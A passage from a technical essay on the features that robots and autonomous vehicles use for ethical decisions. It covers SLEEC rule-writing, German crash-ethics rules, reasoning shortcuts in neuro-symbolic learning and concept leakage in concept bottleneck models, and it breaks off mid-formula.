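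The researchers then replaced the image with a grey patch in cases where the explanation seemed to depend on it. If the explanations were accurate, the rating should often have changed, but it often stayed the same. It changed much less often than when they removed the text behind a text-based explanation. Park and colleagues caution that this test measures sensitivity to the input, not what happens inside the model. Still, if the rating stays the same without the image, an explanation that cites the image is weak evidence that the rating depended on it.

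Jindal and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They asked models to point to objects that a robot could safely handle given a stated limit, such as a ban on touching anything hot from friction. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Letting them reason for longer generally reduced violations, though not steadily for the GPT models. The researchers then trained a robotics model on 200 examples of a fixed reasoning process, which was to list every object in the image, mark each "true" or "false" for meeting the limit, and point only to those marked "true". This model had the lowest violation rate, and its reasoning traces were half as long.

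The fixed form resembles the labelling functions of logical systems, except that the model writes its own list of objects for each scene. The form also makes errors easier to find. The original model correctly identified the hot section of a climbing rope that was smoking from friction, but then pointed to it. Its trace showed that it had misread the request as asking for the objects that broke the rule. The retrained model marked the hot rope "false" and pointed elsewhere. Its answer matched its labels in that example, but the study did not test whether changing a label would change the answer. The training also rewarded safe answers directly, so the improvement may not come from the written list.

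In Google's current robots, one model instructs another in language. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans a task and directs a second model, which turns images and instructions into movement. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the reasoning model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models, and that it stops a humanoid robot when someone comes close. A new version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when unsure. The robot's movement therefore depends on the words passed to the second model as well as the camera images that model receives.

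Designers could make the text the sole input, as in Yang and colleagues' caption mode. The action would then have to depend on the description, although a description can still carry information in ways that its words do not suggest. But one false sentence, such as "the corridor is clear", could make the robot run over somebody's hand. If the robot also acts on the image, it may avoid the hand despite the false sentence, but its written reasons become a less reliable guide to what it will do. Designers could let either the description or a separate person detector stop the robot in the corridor, but this would cause more false alarms.

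## Who chooses the features, and what must be left out

Somebody has to decide what goes into the layer, whether it contains numbers, logical statements or sentences. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for making this decision. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers work together to turn social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms into rules a machine can follow. The main example is a robot that helps people dress at home.

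### From autonomy to a rule about curtains

The procedure has five stages. The group first lists the principles that matter where the robot will work, starting from Ross's duties and adding laws, professional codes and cultural sources. Respect for autonomy is one of these principles. The group then gives each principle a *proxy*, something concrete enough to act on, and links it to what the robot can do. One proxy for autonomy is following the user's instructions, which the robot receives through voice recognition. This produces the preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

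In the third stage, the group looks for ways the rule could damage other principles. Opening the curtains while someone is dressing could expose them to the neighbours, so the rule threatens privacy. In the fourth stage, the group decides which principle matters more in this setting and writes an exception, called a *defeater*. In the fifth, it assesses how the new rule affects each principle and returns to the third stage if it finds another problem.

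| Version of the rule | What the robot does | Principle protected | Fact the robot now needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rule | Opens the curtains when asked | Autonomy | The user has asked |
| First exception | Keeps them closed and explains why | Privacy | The user is undressed |
| Second exception | Opens them after all | Avoiding psychological harm | The user is highly distressed |

Each exception adds a feature to the layer. Townsend and colleagues hold that a group can write rules only about things the robot can detect. Their robot can recognise distress from speech and facial expressions, but its listed capabilities do not include detecting whether someone is undressed. The first exception therefore requires either a new detector or a different rule.

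A new feature can also create new duties. A system that recognises emotions may be legally required to tell people so, and the group adds a rule for this disclosure. The second exception has another gap, because it applies whatever the cause of the user's distress. The robot would open the curtains while the user was undressed even if they were upset about a painful shoulder rather than its refusal to open them.

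The group stops when it sees no further concerns, or when more work would not increase its confidence in the rule. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. The procedure therefore lets the group settle on a rule without resolving Dancy's worry about endless exceptions. They also expect some disagreements to remain, and do not test whether two groups would arrive at the same rules.

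### Software that looks for conflicts and gaps

Later work expresses these rules in a restricted language that software can analyse. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless a condition holds". The language's vocabulary consists of *events*, such as a fall or a call for help, and *measures*, which are values the robot can look up, such as whether the user is busy.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply such tools to a care robot with two emergency rules:

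- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, make no call for several minutes.

The software finds a conflict if someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then sounds. The first rule requires a call while the second forbids one. Shortening the ban to one minute resolves the conflict.

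A second check, which compares the rules with the robot's purpose, shows that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because that person cannot assent. The measure "assents" is false both for someone who refuses and for someone who cannot answer. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by adding a measure for whether the user is responsive, so that the ban on calling for help applies only to a responsive person who does not assent. The robot then needs to detect whether the user is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

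The repaired rule still has a gap. A person with a concussion who replies with something unrelated is responsive but has not assented. The robot therefore must not call during the first minute, and after that no rule requires it to call. The software can find this gap only if somebody first lists helping confused people among the robot's purposes.

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested this kind of software on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system and a self-driving car. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand first. The software still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases in which the rules blocked a system's purpose and 38 gaps that allowed behaviour the group considered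 undesirable.

Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, which helps explain why people had missed it. Gaps were almost twice as common as conflicts, and every system had at least one gap. To repair the problems, the groups added 52 rules, along with 15 events or measures in the vocabularies of seven of the nine systems.

These rule sets also show roughly how large a layer can become. The dressing robot's 31 rules used 54 events and 42 measures, although some of the events are the robot's own actions. Feng and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves, but kept the people who built the software apart from those who wrote the rules. The researchers checked whether the rules fit together, not whether a robot could detect what the rules mention.

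Facts can also change while the robot is acting on them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a patient who changes what they consent to while a system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. The controller gets stuck because continuing would violate the new consent, but stopping would defeat the purpose of monitoring. A list of features that includes consent therefore needs a rule for what to do when consent changes during a task.

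Calinescu and colleagues treat cancelling a project as a good outcome if the group can't agree on the rules or the robot can't detect what the rules require. This is a useful safeguard, but a company that has already paid for development has a strong incentive to settle for a rule its existing sensors can support.

### Asking experts what a car should consider

Another way to find features is to ask people for reasons before writing any rules. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, psychology and law.

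The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, emissions, local customs, how the car interacts with people, and how it hands control back to a driver. Five of the categories came from a single expert each, so the list is better evidence of what might matter than of what experts agree on.

The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The passenger has an important meeting. A solid double yellow line prohibits overtaking, and no safe passing zone is visible, but the opposite lane is empty. Only one expert, the specialist in law, said the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should cross the line.

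The other 17 did not necessarily favour overtaking. The questions asked what the car would do and why, so many experts only made a prediction. Some expected the car to obey the line and the impatient passenger to take over and overtake.

The experts all gave safety great weight but disagreed about which action it favoured. Some thought the car should avoid a risky manoeuvre, while others thought holding up traffic would be more dangerous. They also assumed different facts. One expected the car to overtake because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour. To represent these reasons, the layer would need facts about the local law, the queue behind the car and how the cyclist feels about being followed, as well as the positions of the car and the bicycle.

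Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first, and that a car may depart from traffic law within narrow limits when obeying it would defeat more important values. The interviews broadly support putting safety first. The conclusion about traffic law depends on a small group with one legal specialist, and whether a company's software may break the law is partly a question for legislators.

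### Teaching a robot a feature it lacks

People add features through committees and interviews before a robot starts work. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents a way for people to add them later. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm aside. If the robot's features cover only the cup's angle and the length of the path, none of them explains the correction. The robot can then ask the owner to teach it the missing feature.

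The owner does this with *feature traces*. They place the arm where the missing feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and move it steadily to where the feature is weak. If the arm passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the new feature φ should satisfy

φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j.

The owner never has to give a number. A trace of 20 states provides 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons, and a neural network learns the feature φ from several traces. The robot then estimates from corrections or demonstrations how much the feature matters.

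Bobu and colleagues compared this with a method that learns the person's preferences directly from demonstrations, without separate features. That method needs much more data because one demonstration of a cup moving around a laptop has many possible explanations, including a preference for curved paths. In experiments with a real robot arm, the traces produced features close to the intended ones. When the robot already knew some of the features, learning the missing one also helped it learn preferences that applied better to new situations. Non-experts could teach useful features in a simulated study, but the advantage was less clear when robots learned all their features from novices' imprecise traces.

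The method suits features that a person can increase or decrease by moving the robot. It could teach a care robot when it is too close to someone who is dressing. It would be hard to use for consent, because a person cannot gradually change a patient's willingness by moving the robot's arm. Traces also cannot teach a robot about a refusal that it cannot hear or look up.

A robot might need less training if it grouped situations as people do. Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024). They asked people to judge actions described in writing, and asked both people and several language models how similar the actions were. Learning agents then repeatedly chose actions and received the human judgement of each choice as a reward. Agents that used similarity judgements closer to people's made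 fewer harmful choices while learning and judged new actions better. The result held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

The likely reason is that an agent applies each lesson to other actions it treats as similar. After a bad rating for reading a patient's diary, an agent should avoid reading the patient's letters but not the medical chart. An agent that groups actions by their wording could get both wrong. However, the study described the actions in text, so an agent never had to recognise a diary. People's sense of similarity also includes their prejudices. An agent that learned to group strangers by ethnicity, as some people do, would be more human-like without being more ethical.

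### Choices hidden in a description

Even a short list of facts that everyone accepts as true can determine the verdict. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) illustrates this with a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. The launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile and be destroyed, leaving the factory under threat, or destroy the launcher and let the missile harm the civilians.

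They describe the outcome with four facts: whether the civilians are safe, whether the factory is safe, whether the drone is undamaged and whether it has reached its goal. They then judge each option by three ethical theories.

| Theory | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Duty, with both acts classed as good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
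| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how the facts are compared |

Under double effect, blocking the missile is unacceptable because the drone's destruction is both a bad fact and the means of saving the civilians. If a designer left damage to the drone off the list of bad facts, only the missed goal and the threat to the factory would remain. Neither is a means of saving anyone, and Bonnemains and colleagues treat both as proportionate to saving the civilians, so blocking the missile would be acceptable. The verdict therefore depends on whether a machine's destruction counts as a harm, which cannot be measured with a sensor. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a life is at stake.

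Destroying the launcher fails under one of their two methods for comparing facts, partly because it has an extra benefit. That method requires the harm to the civilians to be proportionate to each benefit separately, and they count it as proportionate to saving the factory but not to keeping the drone intact. If the list included only the civilians and the factory, the option would pass. Both the list and a flaw in the comparison method contribute to this result, but someone who saw only the verdict could not tell which was responsible.

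Defining the categories involves further choices. The factory counts as "goods", although people may work there. "Humans harmed" covers both a bruise and twenty deaths, and ranking people above goods means that either outweighs any amount of property. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking ignores the size of the harm. They also point out that people choose and calibrate the sensors, and tend to collect facts that suit their purpose.

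### Traits that should not decide who is hit

Designers also have to decide which facts a system must not use. The best-known study of such facts is the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when a crash is unavoidable. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and young people over old.

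Bonnemains and colleagues object that the website sorted people into categories and so led visitors to choose by category. A visitor who is told only that one pedestrian is an executive and the other is homeless has little else on which to base a choice. The answers can show how people use information about a trait when they are given it, but not whether they think a car should have that information.

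A German government-appointed ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected some of these distinctions in the twenty rules it published in 2017. In unavoidable accidents, the ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

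A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act made part of the commission's rule binding. Section 1e requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. Unlike the commission's rule, the Act does not list the characteristics.

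The German rules are compatible with the preference for sparing humans over animals found in the Moral Machine survey. They leave only limited room for the preference for sparing more people, and they exclude the preference for sparing the young. The survey and the rules can conflict without either being mistaken, because the survey measures what people prefer and the rules protect people from some of those preferences. A majority's wish to spare the young is a poor justification for exposing older pedestrians to more risk.

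### When being a child matters

Removing age from the layer would be the simplest way to obey such a ban, but the car could then no longer tell children from adults. Because a child at the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road, the car would drive too fast past children or too slowly past everyone.

German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help. The Road Traffic Act requires autonomous vehicles to follow the traffic rules for drivers, and the same section bans weighting by personal characteristics. A car therefore has to recognise children to avoid endangering them, but must not rank their lives above others' if a collision becomes unavoidable.

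The experts' views in the cyclist study contained a similar tension within one category. Suryana and colleagues grouped equal treatment of all road users and extra protection for vulnerable ones under "fairness". These are compatible when a car slows down for everyone who might step out, but they can conflict when it must hit one of two people.

Suppose a car must hit either a child or an adult, and the chance of severe injury is 50% for the child and 30% for the adult. A system that minimises severe injuries will always hit the adult. Its designers could say that it counts every injury equally and never uses age as a measure of worth. The adult could reply that age still decided who was hit. The commission's rule supports the adult, because it names physical constitution, which is what makes the child easier to injure. The rule also gives the designers some support, because it allows for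 reducing the number of injuries.

The two uses of age have opposite effects on older people. An 80-year-old is more easily injured than a 30-year-old, so a system that minimises injuries would tend to spare the older person. A system that followed the Moral Machine's average preference would tend to spare the younger one. Designers who say they use age only to predict injury should therefore be willing to accept a system that tends to spare older people.

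Geisslinger and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving age out of their injury model. If the car in the example assumed a 40% injury rate for everybody and chose at random whom to hit, the average chance of severe injury would be 40%, compared with 30% if it always hit the adult. Equal treatment in this sense would raise the average risk of severe injury, and the child would be the person most likely to be harmed.

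A designer could supply age to the part of the system that predicts movement and sets the speed, and withhold it from the part that chooses between people in an emergency. This separation is better than deleting age, but it is incomplete. Suppose the car must steer towards either a child or an adult. The system predicts a 90% chance of hitting the child if the car steers that way, but only a 70% chance for the adult, because adults are better at jumping clear. If either has a 40% chance of injury when hit, the expected harms are 0.36 and 0.28, and the car steers towards the adult. Age has affected the choice through the probability of a collision, even though the final calculation does not include it.

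Removing that influence would make the car's prediction worse when accuracy matters most. Deleting the label "child" would not be enough, because height and gait carry much of the same information. It is a legal and moral question whether a ban on weighting people by age also covers accurate predictions that depend on age. Engineers need an answer before they can decide what information each part of the system may receive.

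## Whether a feature means what its name says

A ban on weighing people's lives by age works only if engineers know which features contain information about age. Any rule about features depends on each feature containing what its name suggests. But a self-driving car might stop at all the right moments even though its "red light" feature switches on for pedestrians.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the general difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in a Chinese dictionary finds only more Chinese words. A program that handles the symbol "pedestrian" by rules is in a similar position unless something connects the symbol to pedestrians. This connection is the symbol's *grounding*, and in a moral feature layer the feature extractor has to provide it.

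Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review the theory of when training produces the right connection. The systems they study combine a neural network with logical rules, and have these elements:

- The *concept extractor* is a network that turns an image into concepts such as "pedestrian". It corresponds to the feature extractor, and its concepts correspond to features.
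- The *knowledge* is a fixed set of rules that people write in advance.
- The *label* is the output that the rules derive from the concepts, such as "stop". (The labelling functions of logical systems, by contrast, supply the concepts themselves.)

Training examples usually pair an image with the correct label but not the concepts, which are expensive to annotate. The people who write the rules name the concepts, but nothing in this training compares those names with the image. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the labels are correct and obey the rules, but the concepts do not match the world. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns only from the sums of two handwritten digits. The network could read every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. Its training score on those pairs would already be perfect, so further training would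 not correct the misreading.

### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

In a simplified driving task from the overview, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. Suppose all four combinations of pedestrian and red light occur in the training data, and the network can learn to report any combination for any scene. There are then 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings from true combinations to reported ones.

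| True scene | Correct decision | Reports that produce it | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |

The choices are independent, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings always give the correct decision. Only one is intended, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. Eight of the 27 describe every stopping scene wrongly. More images would not rule out the shortcuts, because the data already contain every combination. In general, M descriptions that lead to the same label multiply the number of successful mappings by M^M.

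Now suppose engineers put the same extractor in an ambulance with a new rule that lets it pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. Assume the ambulance always registers correctly whether there is an emergency.

For the system to pass a clear red light, the extractor must report the "red light only" scene correctly, which leaves one of its three choices. For the system to stop for pedestrians, the extractor must report each of the two pedestrian scenes as "pedestrian only" or "both", which leaves two choices for each. That leaves 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 mappings.

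| Behaviour in an emergency | Mappings |
|---|---|
| Drives on in at least one scene with a pedestrian | 15 |
| Stops for every pedestrian, but also at a clear red light | 8 |
| Always decides correctly | 4 |

Three of the four successful mappings are still shortcuts, because they get the light wrong in some scenes with a pedestrian, where the light makes no difference under either rule.

Moral features can fail in the same way. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot must stop whenever it detects a "person in distress" or an "obstacle". If the extractor swaps the two, the robot still stops whenever it should, so testing whether it stops won't reveal the error. But if the hospital later added a rule to call staff for a person in distress and steer around an obstacle, the robot would call a nurse for a laundry bag and steer around a patient. It would log "obstacle" as the reason for steering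 around the patient.

Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is correct decisions under the original rules. But shortcuts undermine inspection and reuse, which are two of the main reasons for having a separate layer.

### When rules and data determine the concepts

A concept is *identifiable* if the training data and the rules leave only one possible meaning for it. This depends on the rules, the combinations in the data, the training objective and the mappings the network can learn.

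If the rules require the car to output 2p + r, where p is 1 if there is a pedestrian, r is 1 if the light is red, and each is 0 otherwise, the four scenes have four different labels and no shortcut is possible. The training data also matters. A network that learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5, and therefore of 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3 and 2.

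The overview's main positive result is that if a count like the one above finds no shortcuts, any system that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts. The theorem assumes that each image has one true description and each description has one correct label. It also assumes that the system cannot become more certain of a label by spreading probability across descriptions that call for different labels.

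Realistic tasks are far from this ideal. In one driving benchmark, four yes-or-no labels for the car's actions depend on 20 yes-or-no features. The labels allow at most 16 combinations, so on average at least 65,536 possible descriptions of a scene share the same combination of labels.

A system that makes 99% correct decisions is not guaranteed to have mostly correct features. Marconato and colleagues present a theorem that if several descriptions lead to the same label and the network can learn any mapping, some extractor has zero error on labels and unlimited error on concepts. The standard penalty for a description is −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the true one. In the car example, an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights can give the true description a probability as close to zero as we like, so the penalty grows without limit, while the probability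 of "stop" remains 1.

More restricted networks can come with a guarantee that limits their error on concepts. Suppose the same network reads each of the k items in an input separately, and k copies of one item always give a different label from k copies of another. Sums of digits meet this condition, since two 3s make 6 and no other repeated digit does. A test of whether two binary digits differ fails it, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1, so the network can swap 0 and 1 and still give the right label. When the condition holds, the error on concepts is at most on the order of the kth root of the error on labels. For two digits, a network that gets 1% of sums wrong may still misread roughly 10% of digits, up to a constant factor. The guarantee is this weak because it relies on cases where the network misreads both digits in the same way. Street scenes do not usually divide into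 interchangeable items, so even this guarantee will seldom apply to them.

### Searching for alternative meanings

Designers can look for ambiguity before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check whether exactly one assignment of names satisfies the rules. For example, four images A, B, C and D show the digits 0 to 3, each once. A and D add up to 3, and so do B and C. Eight assignments of digits to images satisfy these rules. Learning that A is 0 leaves two of them, and then learning that B is 1 leaves one, so two labels are enough to identify all four digits. With r possible names and n valid assignments, a designer needs at least log_r(n) labels, rounded up. In the worst case, the designer may have to label every ambiguous image.

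If two names can be swapped without breaking the rules, the names are ambiguous. This check is quick, but it can miss ambiguities that involve more than two names. In rock, paper, scissors, swapping only "rock" and "paper" makes the rules wrong, but they still hold if rock is renamed paper, paper is renamed scissors and scissors is renamed rock. Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large rule set. Their software can list the alternative assignments and suggest extra constraints to remove them. Most of their theory covers only one-to-one assignments, which leaves out networks that merge two concepts into one.

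They also analyse *symmetries*, which are renamings that turn every valid solution into another valid one. Their definition applies the same renaming to every feature, as if all features had the same possible values. Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that this does not fit scenes whose objects have colours, shapes and sizes. Forcing these into one list of values made symmetries appear to leave 90.91% of pairs of solutions in one benchmark unexplained, compared with 0% when each feature could have its own renaming. The faulty version also treated different values as interchangeable depending on the order of the attributes in a configuration file. A moral feature layer mixes distances, categories and yes-or-no facts, so it needs the corrected version.

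Xu also trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits, and found 94 cases that count as shortcuts, in which the networks misread digits but gave the right answer. All 94 involved a product of zero, where one digit is 0 and the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the shortcuts moved to 7. Some of the 94 were probably ordinary misreadings that happened not to affect the answer, since independent misreadings at the networks' own error rates would have produced 6.2 per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed.

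A principle that overrides all others has the same effect as the zero. If "person in the path" always means stop, the decisions in those scenes can't be used to detect errors in the remaining features.

### Remedies and their costs

Each of the following changes to training reduces the 27 mappings in the driving example. The counts assume that training succeeds perfectly.

| Change | Mappings left |
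|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Include emergencies | 4 |
| Include emergencies and a second task of reporting red lights | 1 |
| Label the concepts in scenes with only a pedestrian or only a red light | 3 |
| Label the concepts in all four kinds of scene | 1 |
| Require the system to reconstruct which of the four scenes it saw | 6 |
| Let each feature depend only on its own part of the image | 1 |

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. However, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of features and still get unlabelled ones wrong, and n yes-or-no features have 2ⁿ combinations, so the number of labels needed grows quickly. Another version needs fewer labels. It labels a few typical examples of each concept and trains the network to classify new images by their similarity to these. This works if images of the same concept form clear clusters, which is more plausible for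 traffic lights than for distress. Marconato and colleagues report that both versions prevented all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but not on the driving benchmark. Vision-language models could supply labels with less human work, but they sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

Training on several tasks that share concepts can also remove ambiguity. The overview recommends learning both the sum and the product of two digits, and wrongly claims that the examples (4, 5) and (3, 2) then allow only the intended reading. A network could swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 without changing either sum or product. Adding another task, such as deciding whether the first digit is larger, would exclude the swap. It is worth checking for such shortcuts by computer, because even a careful designer can overlook one in a task with two examples.

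In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) measured the effect of adding rules. Their networks learned the digits 0 to 4 from the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which allow three readings of 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the percentage of digits that three systems read correctly after training.

| Sums used in training | NeurASP | Takemura and Inoue's method | Logic Tensor Networks |
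|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 |
| With 0 + 2 added | 97.4 | 68.3 | 19.1 |
| With 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 also added | 99.3 | 99.5 | 19.1 |

In the first row, NeurASP and the new method score what we would expect from systems that read only 0 and 1 correctly, as both shortcuts do, since those digits make up about 41% of the test images. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only the intended reading, but the new method still misread almost a third of the digits, and a second version of NeurASP, with the same rule written more compactly, stayed at 41.1%. Training can therefore fail to find the concepts even when the rules determine them in theory. The constant 19.1% for Logic Tensor Networks matches the share of zeros, which suggests that they labelled every image 0. That would break the rules, so it would be a failure of training and not a reasoning shortcut.

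*Editing the knowledge* means adding a rule that separates two concepts. For example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together stops a network from labelling pedestrians "red light", if the data include pedestrians in front of green lights. But networks can satisfy a rule without learning from it. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and added the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Several systems satisfied the rule by almost never classifying a rotated image as a 9, and they recognised none of the 6s. A robot with the rule "if a person is in distress, call staff" could similarly satisfy it by never detecting distress.

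*Reconstruction* trains the system to redraw the image from its concepts. This prevents it from merging different scenes, but not from swapping them. The six mappings left in the table are the six ways to arrange the three stopping scenes. Redrawing a street is also much harder than redrawing a digit. Letting each feature depend only on its own part of the image removes all the shortcuts in the driving example, but it requires dividing the image into parts, usually with an object detector that may already have learned from labelled pedestrians.

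When no remedy is sufficient, the system can at least indicate which concepts are ambiguous. The BEARS method trains several extractors to make the same correct decisions through different concepts, and averages their outputs. One extractor may label a pedestrian as a red light while another does the opposite, so the average is uncertain about both. All of them give the same output for green lights, so the average is confident there. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten extractors are enough in practice, and people can use the uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. The main drawback is having to train several networks.

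The layer has to store this uncertainty in the right form. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends spreading probability evenly over all the descriptions that the data cannot separate. For a lone pedestrian, these are "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both", with a probability of 1/3 each. A pedestrian and a red light then each have a probability of 2/3. If the layer stores only these two numbers and treats them as independent, the calculated chance that neither is present is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, although all three descriptions mean "stop". Many systems assume independence because it makes the calculation faster. They usually avoid the false 11% by choosing one description without evidence for it, which hides the ambiguity.

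### Learning the decision rule as well

In the systems described so far, people wrote the decision rule. In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network computes named concepts and a simple second layer learns to predict the output from them. People can then correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. In the original design, annotators label the concepts, but many later versions try to do without these annotations.

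*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning the rule creates many more shortcuts than fixing it, because an error in the concepts and an error in the rule can cancel out. In a task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, the paper counts 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the system learns it. It also extends the earlier theorem by showing that, under similar assumptions, if no such joint shortcut exists, every system that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule, apart from a consistent renaming.

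Their experiments support the theory. A concept bottleneck model that learned to add without any labels for the digits scored 0.98 out of 1 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits, on sums that allow no shortcuts. When the same kind of model learned only whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for the answers but 0.09 for the digits. Even a system with the correct rule built in scored 0.99 for the answers but 0.43 for the digits.

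In another test, the training data left out all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The table shows how well the model answered on those pairs.

| Digits labelled | Rule taught directly | Score on familiar kinds of pair | Score on even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A model can get the familiar pairs right by recording each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, then subtracting the second number from the first. For an even–odd pair, this gives −1, which is not a possible answer. Labelling every digit helped, but the model could still learn a rule that failed on the missing pairs. Reconstruction and two other remedies that need no labels improved neither the concepts nor the rule, although one reduced merging. These are small digit tasks, but a moral layer with a learned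 decision rule would have the same weakness, and in more combinations than anyone could label.

### Information hidden in a number

A concept bottleneck model usually passes on numbers such as "in distress: 0.94", not a plain yes or no. The exact value can carry information that has nothing to do with distress, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose a hospital leaves age out of the layer that decides whom a robot helps first, and the extractor produces these values:

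| Patient | Value of "in distress" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed, under 65 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Distressed, over 65 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Calm, under 65 | 0.06 | No |
| Calm, over 65 | 0.09 | No |

An auditor who rounds the distress values will find that they are always correct, but the decision layer receives the exact values and can work out each patient's age group from them. If staff helped younger patients first in the training examples, joint training encourages the system to encode age in the distress value, because this makes its predictions more accurate. The system must still treat two scenes alike if their exact feature values are the same, but not if they match only in what the features' names describe.

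Writing the decision rule by hand does not fully solve the problem. If engineers train the extractor through that rule to reproduce past decisions, it can learn to exaggerate the distress of younger patients. Training the extractor only on distress labels removes this source of bias, but information about age can still leak into the feature by accident. For example, a detector trained mostly on younger faces may detect distress less reliably in older ones, and its lower values would then indicate age.

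Rounding every value to yes or no before the decision removes most of the capacity to carry hidden information. It also removes real uncertainty, which the decision rule may need. Several rounded features together can still reveal a trait.

Engineers can test for leakage by trying to recover the excluded trait. Write t for the trait, c for the true features and z for the computed ones. Without leakage,

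P(t | z, c) = P(t | c),

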